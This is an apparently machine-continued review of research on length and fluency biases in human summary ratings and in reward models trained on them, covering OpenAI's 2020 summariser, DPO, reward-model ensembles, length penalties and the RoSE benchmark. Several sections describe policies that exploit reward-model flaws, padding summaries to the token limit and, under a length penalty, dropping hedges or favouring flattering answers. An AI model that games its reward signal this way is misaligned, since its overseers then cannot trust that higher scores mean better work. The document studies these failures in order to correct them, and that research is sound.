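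T5's summaries were almost exactly as long as the reference summaries, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for length. T5's summaries scored 0.38 points higher, so raters must have had some reason other than average length to prefer them. T5 copied far more of the article, and raters may have preferred the copying itself or the accuracy that tends to come with it. Faults in the reference summaries could also explain the difference.

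### Adjusting and auditing lead-3

Lead-3 scored 0.69 points higher than the reference summaries, but it was also 161 characters longer on average. Stiennon and colleagues estimated its score at the reference length from its own gain of 0.34 points per 100 characters. Shortening it from 475 to 314 characters would lower its score by 0.34 × 1.61 = 0.55 points, from 6.23 to 5.68. It would still be 0.14 points ahead of the reference summaries, so length would account for about 80% of its original lead.

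Adjusting the reference summaries instead gives a different answer. If they grew to 475 characters and their scores rose at their own rate, they would gain 0.14 × 1.61 = 0.23 points and reach 5.77. Length would then account for only a third of lead-3's lead, and the other 0.46 points would remain. The share depends on which summaries one adjusts, because an extra 100 characters went with a larger rise in score for lead-3 than for the reference summaries. Lead-3's length also depends on how long the reporter's first three sentences happen to be, not on a choice about how much to include.

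The team's audit of 143 comparisons provides evidence that doesn't rely on regression. Reference summaries lost to lead-3 by three points or more in 20 cases and won by a similar margin in only 7. Most of the 20 losing summaries had real faults, such as a missing key point or facts absent from the article. The raters' written explanations also made sense to the researchers.

Excluding the 20 cases would raise the relative score of the reference summaries by about 0.5 points, so bad reference summaries for one article in seven accounted for most of lead-3's advantage. This calculation somewhat favors the reference summaries because it removes their worst losses but keeps their 7 large wins.

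The estimates for length and for these bad summaries, 0.55 and 0.5, add up to more than the whole lead of 0.69, so they must partly overlap. Three full sentences are more likely to contain the key point that a short set of highlights has left out, and the resulting gain appears in a regression as an effect of length.

Two articles that the team printed as random examples illustrate the faults. In one, a Dutch technology company has hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference summary describes the robots as made of old car parts, with security cameras for heads, and first built by an artist for a show. It omits the company and the event, which readers of the site would have known from the headline. It scored 3, while lead-3 mentions both and scored 7. The larger feedback model's summary had 16 words, nine fewer than the reference summary, but scored 5 because it described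 what had happened.

The other article is about a crying toddler whose family had to leave a plane. Its reference summary is long, at about 60 words, and raters gave both it and lead-3 a 6 for coverage. But they gave the reference summary 4 for accuracy and 3 overall, compared with 7 and 6 for lead-3. The reference summary's lower overall score seems to be mainly due to its inaccuracy.

The audit makes it hard to dismiss the preference for lead-3 as a mistake. It is less informative about the other 123 comparisons, where the margins were smaller or favored the other summary. Length or familiar wording is more likely to decide a close comparison than to produce a three-point difference, so a bias may matter least in the cases with the largest margins.

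### How well simple rules match raters' choices

Stiennon and colleagues tested their simple rules, such as picking the longer summary, on four sets of comparisons. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model at the same settings, so differences in quality between models couldn't raise a rule's agreement rate. The table gives the agreement rates, with standard errors. "More probable" means that the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model for that dataset gave the summary a higher log probability, a rough measure of fluency.

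| Source of both summaries | Longer | More copied | More probable | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, supervised 1.3B | 54.4% ± 1.3 | 58.0% ± 1.2 | 61.9% ± 2.1 | 68.6% ± 1.7 |
| Reddit, supervised 6.7B | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 56.4% ± 0.6 | 54.3% ± 1.2 | 70.8% ± 2.6 |
| Reddit, feedback 6.7B | 55.8% ± 2.2 | 52.7% ± 2.1 | 47.3% ± 2.2 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |
| News, supervised 6.7B | 62.4% ± 1.4 | 49.6% ± 1.4 | 47.6% ± 1.4 | 66.9% ± 4.3 |

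Length was the only one of the three features that raters favoured in every set. On Reddit the advantage was modest, partly because the summaries varied little in length. On news it was much larger. Picking the summary with more words matched a rater's choice 62.4% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a second rater and 55.2% for ROUGE. A group of at least three raters matched another rater's choice 74.5% of the time, so raters evidently shared some standards that word count doesn't capture.

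The longer news summary may often have been the better one. The news model's summaries averaged 300 characters, with a standard deviation of 103, and an extra 103 characters can easily hold another fact. The agreement rates don't distinguish a preference for added information from a preference for length itself, because nobody measured how much useful information the extra text contained.

The results for copying fit the idea that raters valued it mainly as a sign of accuracy. On Reddit, the more copied summary won 58.0% of the time when both came from the small supervised model, but only 52.7% when both came from the large feedback model. Better models make fewer mistakes when they paraphrase, so copying does less to prevent errors. The difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is suggestive at best. On news, raters showed no preference for the more copied summary, yet they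 had scored lead-3 highly even though it consists entirely of copied sentences. This again suggests that they liked lead-3 for its content. However, the news model's summaries may all have copied a great deal, which would have left raters few abstractive ones to choose.

On Reddit, the preferences for length and copying were largely separate. The longer summary also contained more copied text in 48% to 51% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Fluency is harder to isolate, because a rater who chooses the less probable summary may be accepting clumsier writing or just choosing the longer text.

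The researchers themselves compared summaries in only one of these sets, the one from the small supervised model. They chose the longer summary 55.5% of the time (±4.3), about as often as the raters did, and they also shared the raters' preference for copying. If the raters' preferences in this set were biases, the researchers, who had designed the task and trained the raters, probably had them too.

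In another test, raters edited summaries to improve them. A second group of raters, who didn't know which version had been edited, preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76.2% when it was shorter. Raters may have preferred the longer edits more often because they liked length, or because those edits improved the summaries more by adding missing facts. Still, they usually recognised a better summary even when it was shorter. The reward models scored the shorter improved versions higher only about 65% of the time.

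## What reward models learned about length from these comparisons

OpenAI's 2020 reward models favoured longer summaries more than the raters did, and training a policy on the models' scores strengthened this tendency further. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Stiennon and colleagues had raters edit summaries to improve them.

### The edit test

The original summaries were either reference summaries or outputs of supervised models. The table shows how often the second group of raters preferred the edited summary and how often the two reward models scored it higher.

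| | Edits that shortened the summary | Edits that lengthened it | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 76.2% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 66.0% | 89.2% | 83.7% |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 63.6% | 86.8% | 81.2% |

The paper's main text gives different figures for the shortening edits, 62.6% for the larger reward model and 76.4% for raters. The reward model was 10 or 14 points below the raters, depending on which figures are right.

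The edit test isolates a length bias better than ordinary comparisons do, because someone has deliberately improved one version while keeping the post and most of the wording the same. If the improved version is also shorter, a preference for length and a preference for quality favor different versions.

The reward models accepted fewer of the shortening edits than the raters did. Some of these edits may have removed useful facts, but that can't explain the gap, because the models and the raters judged the same edits. General weakness can't explain it either, at least for the larger model, which accepted slightly more of the lengthening edits than the raters did. The raters may have had a length bias too, in which case the gap measures only how far the models' bias exceeded theirs.

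The averages in the last column imply that about three quarters of the edits made the summary longer, so most of the problem doesn't show in the overall figures, where the larger reward model was only two points behind people. The set of edits was small and the figures have no margins of error, but both reward models show the same pattern.

### Padding

The reward models did respond to the content of summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in summaries, the larger model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time. When one rater changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her", the score rose by 0.64, which is enough to turn an even choice into a 65% preference.

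Pure repetition was a harder test. The researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice, and the larger model scored the doubled title higher in 42% of cases, even though the repetition adds no information. The smaller model made this mistake in only 15% of cases.

The researchers also added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from r/tifu, a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the padded version higher 66% of the time and the larger one 26%, reversing their earlier order. Length is only one possible reason for preferring the padded version. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people often ask for advice, so a reward model could have learned that good summaries tend to end with a question.

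Extra copied sentences also helped. The larger model scored the first two sentences of a post above the reference summary 26% of the time, and the first three above it 44% of the time. Reddit posts often open with greetings and background, so the third sentence may well have been the first useful one. Raters did not judge these same comparisons, so the tests are better for exposing particular errors than for measuring how far the reward models differed from people.

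### From raters to reward models

Stiennon and colleagues also recorded how often the reward models gave the higher score to the longer of two summaries from the same policy. The table shows these rates alongside the raters' own, with standard errors.

| Source of both summaries | Raters | Reward model, 1.3B | Reward model, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, supervised 1.3B | 54.4% ± 1.3 | 52.6% ± 2.3 | 54.3% ± 2.3 |
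| Reddit, supervised 6.7B | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 59.5% ± 1.2 | 60.3% ± 1.1 |
| Reddit, feedback 6.7B | 55.8% ± 2.2 | 62.0% ± 2.1 | 59.8% ± 2.2 |
| News, supervised 6.7B | 62.4% ± 1.4 | 60.6% ± 1.3 | 64.7% ± 1.4 |

The larger reward model chose the longer summary more often than raters did in three of the four sets. The difference is 3.4 points on summaries from the larger supervised Reddit model, or nearly three standard errors assuming the two rates are independent. The 2.3-point difference on news could easily be chance, and there is no difference on the smaller supervised model's summaries.

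Even the 3.4 points may not be extra bias, because raters are inconsistent and a reward model always gives the same summary the same score. Suppose raters would choose the longer summary in 65% of pairs if they always judged carefully, but they make 30% of their choices at random. They would then choose it in only 60.5% of pairs (0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 50). A reward model that had learned their careful judgments perfectly would choose it in 65% of pairs and would look more biased than the raters. Majority votes should show the same effect, but there were too few of them to tell.

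The edit test doesn't have this weakness. Raters preferred the shortened improvements 76% of the time, so a reward model that learned their preferences without their inconsistency should prefer them more often than that, but the larger model did so 66% of the time. This is much better evidence that the reward model relied on length more than people did.

The preference for copied text did not grow in the same way from raters to reward model. Between Reddit summaries from the larger supervised model, the larger reward model chose the one with more copied text 58.0% of the time, and raters chose it 56.4% of the time. For the smaller supervised model's summaries, the figures were 55.5% for the reward model and 58.0% for raters.

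### From reward models to policies

The next step enlarges a preference far more. As in 2019, the policy's reward was the reward model's score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model ρ. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out the standard result for the policy that strikes this balance best:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × e^( r(x, y) / β )

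If two summaries are equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by *d*, the ideal policy generates the higher-scoring one e^(d/β) times as often.

Stiennon and colleagues set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.05 for their final policies. If a reward model has learned a mild preference for length, giving the longer summary a 55% chance of winning a comparison, the two summaries' scores differ by 0.2. Since 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 and e⁴ is about 55, the ideal policy writes the longer summary about 55 times as often as the shorter one if both were equally probable before training. A real policy doesn't reach this ideal, and a longer summary usually starts out less probable. Still, raters who chose the longer summary only slightly more than half the time could have led to policies that wrote to the token limit. Training works because it magnifies real improvements in the same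 way.

Lowering β magnifies these effects further. Using an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, the researchers trained policies with different values of β and asked raters to compare their summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries in the raters' judgment, but with more training the raters liked them less, even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

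The most heavily trained policy had moved very far from its starting point, with an average log ratio of 250 in the penalty term, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics, the reference summary has 17 words. The most heavily trained policy wrote 34, including "stubbornly postponees", and ended with "pls". Stiennon and colleagues describe such summaries as long and poor, though still roughly faithful to the gist. The policy used many of the same odd phrases in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend, so the reward model must also have had flaws unrelated to length.

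### What held-out comparisons miss

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of training. If the same raters made both the training and test comparisons, a model scores higher for reproducing their bias. For example, if raters choose the longer of two equally good summaries 60% of the time, a reward model that always picks the longer one will match 60% of their choices, while one that ignores length will match 50%. A developer who selects the model with the higher accuracy will therefore choose the biased one.

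On news summaries, the larger reward model matched a rater's choice 66.5% of the time, about as often as a second rater did. Choosing by word count alone came within about four points of that.

Held-out comparisons also contain summaries from before the policy changed, so accuracy on them can hide differences between reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each of three sizes on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, changing only the random seeds. At the largest size, held-out accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the models looked interchangeable. Yet when reward models picked the best of 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. The models agreed even less on summaries produced by reinforcement learning.

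Combining several reward models is a natural remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five at a time, using rules such as taking the median score, or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean so that disagreement lowered the reward. This worked better than a single reward model, especially when the five had different pretraining seeds. The summarisers still became too verbose, though, because all five reward models had learned the same bias from the same raters. Combining models can't remove an error they all share, since they don't disagree about it.

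In the same study, policies trained for factual consistency with the source learned to write summaries that were too short. A summary with fewer statements has fewer chances to be wrong, so a reward for accuracy alone can favour saying very little. Whether reinforcement learning makes summaries too long or too short evidently depends on what the reward measures.

Eisenstein and colleagues scored the trained policies with a larger reward model, but it had been trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models and might make the same mistakes. They therefore added a second judge, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons.

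### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without first building a reward model, but this doesn't prevent the drift towards longer summaries. Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit comparisons. The preferred summaries in that data are on average fewer than three tokens longer than the rejected ones, yet the trained model's summaries were about twice as long as either. The researchers capped its output at 512 tokens rather than 48. Weaker penalties for diverging from the starting model led to longer summaries.

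One can read a score off a DPO policy by comparing it with its starting model:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Training raises this implicit reward for preferred summaries relative to rejected ones. Park and colleagues found that the reward had little or no correlation with length on the human comparison data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the policies' own answers. They conclude that the length bias appears mainly when the policy writes text unlike its training data. This pattern held for both Reddit summaries and chat answers.

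Part of that correlation may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. The reward is a sum over tokens, and a policy tends to generate tokens that it considers more probable than the starting model did. A longer answer would therefore have a higher total even if training had taught no preference for length. The doubling in summary length is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on how the reward is calculated.

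Singhal, Goyal and others studied the link between length and reward in ordinary reinforcement learning in 2023. According to Park and colleagues, that work traced the problem to preference data that favour longer answers. They add that models lengthen their answers by much more than the length gap between preferred and rejected answers in the data, which fits their own result.

Their correction charges the policy α points for every token. In DPO this adds a term to the loss:

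loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected) )

With α at 0.05, one of the values used for Reddit, the length term is 0.5 when the preferred summary is 10 tokens longer. That term alone gives the rater's choice a probability of 62%, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. If the rater chose the shorter summary, the term is −0.5, and the pair has a stronger effect on training because length cannot explain the choice.

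The corrected policies wrote summaries much closer in length to those of the supervised model. When Park and colleagues compared policies that wrote equally long summaries, the correction improved the Reddit win rate by close to 15%. The judge, GPT-4, has a length bias itself. When lengths were not matched, the corrected policies did slightly worse on Reddit, though the difference was not statistically significant.

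In one example, a woman married for 17 years writes that her husband never wants a date night. The uncorrected policy's summary has 112 words, calls him her boyfriend of two years and mentions his dream job twice. The corrected policy's summary has 38 words and correctly calls him her husband. The researchers picked their examples to show the correction succeeding, so this one illustrates the kind of padding DPO can produce but is weak evidence of how common it is.

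### Newer reward models and verbosity

Most of the recent work on length bias concerns chat or question answering. The bias was easy to find there in 2023, when *Loose lips sink ships* reported a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 answers to chat prompts. By 2026, findings were less uniform.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model produced a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer at about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the shorter or the wordier version.

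All five reward models showed a significant difference. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues suspect that this overcorrected.

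Researchers reduced the length bias in both directions without retraining. They subtracted a reward model's average internal activations for concise answers from its average for wordy ones, then removed the resulting direction before the model calculated its score. The model remained accurate on the concise answers. The same reward models may not penalise long summaries, because extra words often add a fact to a summary but may add nothing to a mathematics answer.

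### What corrections do to other features

Some developers change how they train the reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term that discourages the model from basing its scores on features such as length. As the term's weight increased, the reward models ranked shorter responses higher, and the policies trained with them performed better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO calculates an answer's probability, so that length has less influence on training. It reports outputs that were 10–40% shorter and better performance. Both methods are for language models in general, so their results don't show how well they would work on summaries.

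Penalizing length can make a model's answers worse as well as shorter. Lamparth and colleagues trained a chat model with a current reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. They tested three penalty strengths, each with four random seeds. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions also fell, from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy and confidence did not change in training without the penalty, so the penalty was the cause.

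Their explanation is that reward models also favour confident answers, and that hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty further pushes the policy to drop its hedges. They call this bias substitution, and it can happen whenever the feature that developers penalise is correlated with another that the reward model scores wrongly. For example, in answers to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, they found that responses endorsing the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so penalising length there could favour flattery.

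In the 2020 comparisons, the shorter summary was usually also the more predictable one, so a length penalty might push a summariser towards smooth, generic wording. It might also reduce how much of the source the summary covers. Nobody has shown either effect in OpenAI's summarisers, but one would have to measure both predictability and coverage to rule them out.

Testing a corrected reward model on existing answers will not reveal whether a policy trained with it will exchange one bias for another. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four constructed cases that have the same test answers, the same true quality and the same reward model scores before and after correction. Only the policy's starting point differs. After training, one policy improves without picking up another bias, one improves but picks up another bias, one exchanges a bias for another without improving, and one gets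 worse. To tell these cases apart, researchers must train the policy, or at least use the reward model to select from its outputs, and then measure quality and the other features. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence of this kind.

They also found that a correction for length bias can work when answers to all prompts are pooled but fail among answers to the same prompt. One published method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in the pooled answers. But a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

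A correlation of zero may be the wrong target. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes its own correction but acknowledges that people often have good reason to prefer detail, in both summarisation and question answering, and sometimes explicitly ask for it. The right amount of credit for length therefore depends on the request. The edit test handles this better than a correlation does, because it measures whether a reward model favours good cuts without penalising the model for favouring good additions.

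## The 2022 RoSE study of ratings given without the source article

When raters scored news summaries without seeing the articles, they favoured nearly the same systems as when they could see the articles. In both cases, systems that wrote longer summaries tended to score higher. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, call such preferences input-agnostic, meaning that a rater can have them without knowing anything about the source.

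The experiment is part of RoSE, a benchmark of about 22,000 scored summaries from 28 systems on three datasets. The comparison of rating methods covered only 1,200 summaries, from 12 systems on 100 CNN/DM articles. Each summary received three ratings under every method. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a qualification test. Liu and colleagues do not say how many people took part.

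### Four ways of rating the same summary

In the first method, raters saw no article. They imagined each text as a summary of a longer news article and scored how good they thought it was, from 1 to 5. In the second, they read the article and scored how well the summary captured its key points. They were told to consider whether the summary contained all the important aspects and only those, so padding should have lowered its score.

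The other two methods used the CNN/DM reference summary in place of the article. In one, raters scored from 1 to 5 how similar the information in each summary was to that in the reference, ignoring differences in wording. In the other, the researchers listed single facts from the reference, called atomic content units. Raters marked each fact as present in or absent from the summary being rated, and the score was the share present.

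For example, one reference summary says that Arsenal's goalkeeper David Ospina "clattered" the footballer Oscar in a match against Chelsea. The researchers split the summary into nine facts, including that Chelsea did not get a penalty, that Oscar is Brazilian and that Didier Drogba replaced him. A summary that contains seven of the nine facts scores 0.78.

Raters agreed on these facts far more than on anything else. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.76 for content units across the benchmark. For the 1-to-5 scores, it was 0.35 without the article, 0.22 with it and 0.27 for similarity to the reference. Raters agreed least when they had read the article, even though they then had the most information. They had to decide which parts of it mattered, and readers differ about that.

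### How the ratings were related

Liu and colleagues calculated each correlation in two ways. For the first, they averaged each system's scores over the 100 articles and calculated the correlation across the 12 averages. For the second, they calculated the correlation across the 12 summaries of each article, then averaged the correlations over all the articles. The content-unit scores in this table include a correction that keeps longer summaries from gaining an advantage.

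| Correlation between | Across systems | Within an article |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with and without the article | 0.926 | 0.526 |
| Length and ratings without the article | 0.833 | 0.431 |
| Length and ratings with the article | 0.875 | 0.545 |
| Ratings with the article and similarity to the reference | −0.247 | 0.070 |
| Ratings with the article and content units | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| Ratings without the article and similarity to the reference | −0.061 | 0.056 |
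| Ratings without the article and content units | 0.048 | 0.082 |
| Similarity to the reference and content units | 0.762 | 0.355 |
| Length and similarity to the reference | −0.550 | −0.107 |

Twelve systems is a small sample for estimating a correlation. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.926 runs from about 0.75 to 0.98, so the first two methods are clearly correlated. The interval around −0.247 runs from about −0.72 to 0.38, which is too wide to show whether the correlation is positive or negative. The within-article figures are better evidence that ratings with the article had little to do with similarity to the reference. Noise lowers all of these figures, but the two reference-based methods still correlated at 0.355 with each other, so noise alone can't explain a figure as low as 0.070.

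Length doesn't fully explain the resemblance between the first two methods. Their system averages still correlate at about 0.74 after controlling for length. Raters must also have been responding to something else that they could see without the article.

Copying doesn't seem to be the explanation. Liu and colleagues also report rank correlations, which compare orderings and are usually lower than the figures above. Among summaries of the same article, ratings given with the article had a rank correlation of 0.42 with length, but only 0.12 with density, 0.07 with fragment coverage and 0.06 with an automatic fluency score. The fluency result is weak evidence about whether raters value fluency, since the score may be a poor measure of it and the systems may all have written fluently enough.

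The team also tried to predict the scores that individual raters gave with the article, using four raters who had rated the summaries of around 20 articles. A rater's own earlier scores, given without the article, were a better predictor (correlation of 0.404) than the average of other raters' scores with the article (0.188). However, there were only four raters, and some of the match could come from raters remembering a summary and wanting to be consistent.

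### How GPT-3 went from first to last

The researchers then used the same methods to compare BART and BRIO, which were trained on CNN/DM, with GPT-3 and T0, which are general language models that can summarise on request. The content-unit scores in this comparison are the share of facts each summary included, with no correction for length.

| | Average words | Without the article | With the article | Similarity to the reference | Content units |
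|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |
| Reference summaries | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 ranked first under both methods that ignored the reference summary and last under both that used it, while BRIO rose from third to first. A 2022 study by Goyal and others had found a similar reversal. According to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024), people in that study preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of fine-tuned models, but automatic metrics scored GPT-3's much lower.

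GPT-3's and BART's summaries were equally long on average, so length can't explain why raters preferred GPT-3's. GPT-3's lead also grew from 0.14 to 0.24 points when raters had the source article. This suggests that raters weren't judging writing style alone, since the article shouldn't affect a preference based only on style, but the increase is small and could be due to chance.

BRIO's summary of the Oscar article names Ospina, gives the minute of the collision and mentions the half-time substitution. It contains seven of the nine facts. GPT-3's contains only three, partly because it spends a sentence on television pundits, who thought the referee should have given a penalty and in some cases a red card. Raters with the article scored GPT-3 higher, 4.00 to 3.33, while raters comparing the summaries with the reference scored BRIO higher, 3.66 to 3.33. The pundits' verdict seems reasonable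 to include in a summary of a disputed collision, but it doesn't add to the content-unit score because the reference summary leaves it out.

Fine-tuned models have an advantage on this score because they learned from CNN/DM highlights what the sites' editors tended to include, and content units measure how well a summary matches those choices. Even BRIO's summaries included only 43% of the facts in the highlights. The score doesn't show whether the rest of each summary contained other important facts from the article or just filler.

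### What a rater can judge without the article

A rater who hasn't seen the source article can't tell whether a summary has fabricated a quotation or left out a key point. If this rater's scores nearly match those of someone who has read the article, the second rater may not be using the article much. Ratings given with the article had a correlation of 0.875 with summary length, which on its own could mean that raters were rewarding longer summaries for covering more of the article. That explanation is harder to accept because length correlated almost as strongly with the ratings Liu and colleagues collected without the article.

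I would expect this argument to be weaker than it looks, however, for a reason in the design.

 

Raters scored all the systems' summaries of an article in a single task, even when they weren't shown the article. They could therefore have judged coverage and accuracy to some extent by comparing the summaries. For example, they could have noticed when one summary left out a detail that most of the others mentioned, or made a claim that contradicted all the others. Nobody knows whether they did this, but showing each rater only one summary per article would have ruled it out.

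Raters can also judge some real qualities from the summary alone. For example, the last sentence of the reference summary about Oscar calls him "Brazilian" without making clear who that is, which a rater can find confusing without reading the article. Such faults may partly explain the reference summaries' low scores without the article, and a reader with the article would be right to mark the summaries down for them too.

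A rater who guesses that a longer summary contains more may be correct. The 12 systems' summaries averaged between 55.5 and 77.6 words. Across the systems, the published averages for length and for the uncorrected share of content units correlate at about 0.76, so systems that wrote longer summaries tended to include more of the reference summaries' facts. A preference formed without reading the article can therefore predict coverage fairly well, though raters may still have given longer summaries more credit than the extra facts deserved.

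It also changes how the near-zero correlations should be interpreted. Across systems, the scores raters gave when they could see the article had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the share of the reference summary's words that a system included, and −0.52 with the share of the system's own words that came from the reference. Raters thus favoured systems that included more of the reference and also more material from outside it. Both reference-based methods penalise a summary for added material or correct for its length, and every system's summaries were longer than the reference summaries. The methods' results therefore differ partly because the methods favour different summary lengths.

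The systems differed in more than length. Two of the three that wrote the most, MatchSum and BRIO-Ext, build their summaries from sentences extracted from the article, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of extraction. The within-article correlations don't solve this, because they still compare one system with another. OpenAI's 2020 comparisons avoid the problem by using summaries from the same news model, and their results agree with RoSE's. Together, the two studies make it hard to doubt that raters favoured longer news summaries. RoSE can't show how often they were wrong to. That would require content units written from the article, to check whether the summaries that raters liked before reading the article covered it better.

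### The warning about models trained on human feedback

Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback "may overfit unconstrained human evaluation", meaning ratings that ask for a general judgment without specifying what the summary should be like. As in OpenAI's 2019 experiment, a model trained to satisfy raters' tastes would score well with similar raters, even where those tastes have nothing to do with the source. Liu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which quality a rating should measure, and treating length separately.

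The mechanism is plausible because OpenAI's policies had learned to write up to the token limit. But RoSE offers only indirect evidence of it. The study used a version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations and on outputs that people rated highly, and did not compare it with a version that lacked that training.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared GPT-3 with and without such training. For CNN/DM summaries prompted without examples, raters judged 76% of the original model's summaries accurate and 99% of the tuned model's. Coherence rose from 2.65 to 4.15 out of 5, and relevance from 3.50 to 4.60. Accuracy is the only one of these qualities that raters can't properly judge without the article, so the training seems to have done more than satisfy their existing tastes. But raters may check a summary less strictly when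 it reads well, which would exaggerate the gain in accuracy.

### Are the reference summaries a better standard?

Zhang and colleagues object to treating reference summaries as the ground truth. In their ratings, CNN/DM reference summaries scored below those of most systems: 84% were judged accurate, and they scored 3.20 for coherence. In response to the proposal to match summaries with references fact by fact, they argue that even good references may be too restrictive, because an article can be summarised acceptably in many ways.

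Zhang and colleagues conclude that the references are poor because raters with the article said so, but Liu and colleagues doubt the judgments of such raters, so using this evidence against them would be circular. OpenAI's 2020 audit avoids this problem because its researchers checked the losing reference summaries themselves and found that most had real faults. Liu and colleagues accept that reference quality is a limitation. They also give every fact equal weight, so the fact that Ospina is a goalkeeper counts as much as the fact that Chelsea didn't get a penalty.

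To get better references, Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers and asked for about 50 words per article. They also adjusted GPT-3's instructions so that its summaries were almost the same length, averaging 52.0 words against the writers' 53.2. Six raters compared 100 pairs. Overall they liked the two kinds of summary equally, even though GPT-3 copied much longer passages than the writers did. They agreed so little about individual pairs (an alpha of 0.07) that the choice seems to have been mostly personal taste. If raters in general strongly preferred the model's way of writing, that preference should have shown up here, so GPT-3's large lead over the reference summaries in RoSE is probably due more to those references being flawed and short.

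### How later studies have used RoSE

Later researchers seem to have reused RoSE's ratings more than they have repeated the experiment. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) trains models to write and match content units automatically, and *PreSumm* (2025) uses the content-unit score as the ground truth for predicting how well systems will summarise a document. Both therefore depend on what the writers of the reference summaries chose to include. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) describes the score as the share of an article's facts that a summary captures, although the facts come only from the reference summary.

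*Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) tests its automatic metric on both the reference-based and the reference-free ratings. The same metric can look good or useless depending on which ratings it is compared with. In RoSE, the standard ROUGE score on single words had a rank correlation across systems of 0.64 with content units and −0.21 with ratings given with the article.

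Some newer studies divide the rater's task instead. In *SEAHORSE* (2023), raters see only the summary while they answer questions about comprehensibility, repetition and grammar. They then see the article and judge whether it supports the summary, and whether the summary is concise and includes the main ideas. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives raters the source from the start and tells them to check claims against it and score each quality independently. It then asks them to rank six summaries by overall quality, so the same general preferences can still influence the ranking. Neither study collects an overall score before raters see the article, so neither can measure how much that first impression affects later answers.

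## Fluent summaries and the factual errors raters miss

Raters miss many of the factual errors in well-written text, and they miss more when the text sounds confident. It is less clear that fluency itself causes this, because the closest experiment varied tone rather than fluency, and most other studies only measured correlations between scores.

Raters can reasonably prefer the more fluent of two equally accurate summaries, since people have to read them. Fluency becomes a problem when it affects the accuracy score. One possible cause is a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. Another is that checking a claim against the source takes effort, and raters have no particular reason to make that effort when a sentence reads smoothly. Asking about each quality separately may reduce a halo effect, but raters who don't check the source need more time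 or a smaller task.

To test directly whether fluency hides factual errors from raters, researchers would take summaries with known errors, write a fluent and a clumsy version of each, and compare how many errors raters catch in each version. The main studies use less direct methods.

### Readability and coverage

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) asked crowd raters to score summaries that experts had already scored for the Text Analysis Conference, a shared test of summarising systems. Each 100-word summary covered ten news articles. The crowd raters read two reference summaries instead of the articles, and earned 7 cents for each summary they scored. Both groups scored overall and linguistic quality from 1 to 10, and the crowd raters also scored content.

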